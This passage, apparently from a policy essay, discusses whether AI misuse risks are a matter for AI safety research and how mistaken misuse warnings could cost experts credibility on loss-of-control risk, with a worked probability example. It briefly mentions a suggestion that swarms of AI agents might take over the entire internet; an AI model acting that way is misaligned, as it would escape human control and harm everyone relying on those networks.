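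More fundamentally, the two computer scientists don't accept that AI-assisted biological attacks are a problem for AI safety researchers to solve through methods such as alignment. They think AI amplifies existing weaknesses, and that society should invest in withstanding pandemics and cyberattacks whatever their cause. A government that agreed would fund public health agencies and network defenders rather than AI safety institutes, so political support won on misuse wouldn't lead to funding for research on loss of control.

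Safeguards on models are still useful when pandemic preparation improves, because they work at a different stage of an attack. But the objection is serious for the legitimacy argument, which depends on officials seeing misuse as a problem with AI models. The two also describe experts in a neighbouring field failing to take up a less familiar danger. They think Amodei's suggestion that swarms of agents might take over the entire internet deserves study. They also think cybersecurity researchers have the right skills to study it, but see little interest from those researchers.

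### What a false alarm would cost

If officials listen to warnings about loss of control because they trust the experts on misuse, a mistaken warning about misuse could make them less willing to listen to those experts about either risk. As an invented example, suppose a minister thinks there is a 70% chance that an institute is reliable (90% of its warnings are right) and a 30% chance that it is alarmist (only 30% are right). The minister should then give its next warning a 72% chance of being right (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3).

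If a misuse warning proves correct, that figure rises to about 83% for the next warning, but it falls to 45% if the misuse warning proves wrong. When a reputation starts out good, a failure lowers it more than a success raises it.

Some misuse warnings already look weaker. The laboratory trial in which AI models gave novices no clear advantage is awkward for anyone who told ministers that beginners could soon make viruses, although the trial was too small to rule out a real effect. In December 2026, the White House repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Officials who remember several such episodes may discount the next warning, even if it is about loss of control. If they judge each kind of warning separately, doubts about misuse would do less damage to warnings about loss of control, but trust earned on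 misuse would not carry over either.

Warnings about misuse have an advantage because events can confirm them. A series of attacks on government departments makes the people who predicted them more believable. A warning about permanent loss of control can't earn trust in the same way, because only the event everybody wants to prevent would confirm it.

Lambert worries about the reverse effect, that claims about extinction could reduce support for work on misuse. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure and biological risks seriously. After Coxon's resignation, he expected people who want faster development to dismiss all safety work as the delusion of "doomers", including the work of misuse researchers who never made claims about extinction.

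AISI partly protected itself by calling its November conclusion highly uncertain. Burnham repeated those words to the committee, but his office left them out of its press statement.
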